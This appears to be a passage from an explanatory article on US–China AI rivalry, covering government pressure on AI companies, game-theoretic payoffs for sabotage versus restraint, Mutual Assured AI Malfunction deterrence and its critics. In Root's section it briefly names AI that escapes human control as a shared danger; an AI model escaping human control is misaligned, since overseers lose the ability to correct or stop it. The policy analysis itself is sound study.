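Even a short interruption may have lasting effects. After June, a bank in Frankfurt or a hospital in Seoul knew that an order from Washington could cut it off from its AI supplier overnight. Segal warns that if the American government politicises its relations with AI companies, other countries may mistrust American technology and adopt it more slowly. A downloadable Chinese model is weaker, but nobody can switch it off once a customer has a copy.

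However, commercial pressure does not always push companies towards open sale, because a company that needs investors has reason to give officials some of what they want. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it agreed to closer cooperation with the government. Bove points out that open hostility between them, or investors' fear that officials would turn off its models again, could have obstructed the share sale.

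### Why a rival might act first

A rival cannot easily tell what a state will do with its AI. A data centre that analyses medical scans one week could be used to design weapons the next, and a promise to use it only for medicine would be hard to check. The rival may therefore prepare for the worst use. Commercial models on classified military networks give it more reason to do so, and an attempt to block the spread of AI would add to that reason. Davidson thinks a country would need to block that spread to outgrow the rest of the world.

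Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival's AI project will let the rival dominate it, and it counts that outcome as a loss of 100. Sabotage would halve the chance but cause a loss of 15 through retaliation and reduced trade. It would then reduce the expected loss from domination by only 10, so it would not be worthwhile. If the government's estimate rose to 40%, sabotage would reduce that expected loss by 20 and become worthwhile. The break-even point is 30%, and a frightened government's estimate could exceed that even if the rival's aims were purely commercial.

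*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes turning this fear into a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If a state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by hacking it so that training failed, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. If every state believed this, none would make the attempt, so nobody would have to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position. They want states to make clear what would provoke each kind of attack, and to build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

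### Restraint or sabotage as a game

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, Root (2026) uses game theory to study the same rivalry. Root starts with a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, although both would be better off if neither did. The illustrative payoffs below combine growth and security, with the American payoff first.

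| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **United States sabotages** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 6 from sabotage and 5 from restraint. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 from sabotage and nothing from restraint. Sabotage is better for the United States either way, and the same is true for China, so both sabotage and get 2, although they could have had 5 if both had held back. Root reaches the same result, in which mutual cooperation produces the highest economic growth but both states choose sabotage if they play only once.

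A repeated game can make restraint worthwhile, because each state can threaten to answer sabotage with sabotage from then on. A state that cheats gains 1 in the first year and loses 3 in every later year, so whether the threat deters it depends on how much weight it gives to the future. The table shows how much each year must count, compared with the year before, for restraint to be the better choice.

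| | Rival discovers sabotage after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage brings 6 a year until discovery | 25% | 63% |
| Sabotage brings 20 a year, because the saboteur gets a powerful new weapon first | 83% | 94% |

Verification makes restraint easier by shortening the time in which a state can cheat unnoticed, but it helps much less when the gain from cheating is very large. Even the table's bottom row is optimistic, because a state with a decisive weapon might not have to fear punishment at all.

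This may be one reason why Root's conclusions are gloomier than those of the textbook repeated game. In Root's models, repeated play, the prospect of such "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike each make the rivalry worse.

Root does find that shared dangers, such as misuse of AI or AI that escapes human control, could create conditions for cooperation. Suppose that sabotage by either state makes both hurry and neglect safety, which lowers each one's payoff by 2. A state that sabotages alone now gets 4, less than the 5 from mutual restraint. Each state gets 0 if both sabotage, and a state that holds back while the other sabotages gets −2.

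Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* gives a version in which two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. Mutual restraint and mutual sabotage can both last, because neither side gains by changing course alone. With the payoffs above, each state should hold back if it is at least 67% sure that the other will too. Inspections could therefore lead a state to hold back by raising its confidence from, say, 50% to 80%.

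### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

The nuclear analogy is weak partly because a missile launch is easy to detect, while there may be no clear moment when ordinary AI research becomes a bid for dominance. Senior people at Google have disagreed publicly about how close the company is to self-improving AI, and foreign spies would probably know less than they do.

Sabotage might also achieve very little. By the Institute for Progress's figures, destroying half of a leading country's AI chips would set it back by only about three months. The attacker would have to strike repeatedly, while the leader kept hidden copies of its models. A well-timed attack that ruined a long training run or killed key researchers might do more damage.

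Bombing data centres in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state, so its leaders might not believe the threat. Hacking is less dangerous for the attacker, but it deters nobody if the victim mistakes it for an ordinary fault. The threat of attack could also encourage governments to hide their projects underground or finish them sooner. That would make it harder to carry out the inspections that restraint most depends on.

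Other researchers would rely less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between the powers more stable. Speed would shorten the period in which each government has to guess what the other can do, but would also leave less time to agree on inspections.

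*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster, whoever is ahead, by making its AI industry harder to damage and preparing to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. In the first payoff table, defences that cut a saboteur's gain from 6 to 4 would make restraint the better choice for any state that expected restraint from its rival. But a rival could not be sure what the defences were for, because a data centre that can survive an attack protects weapons research just as well as hospital records.
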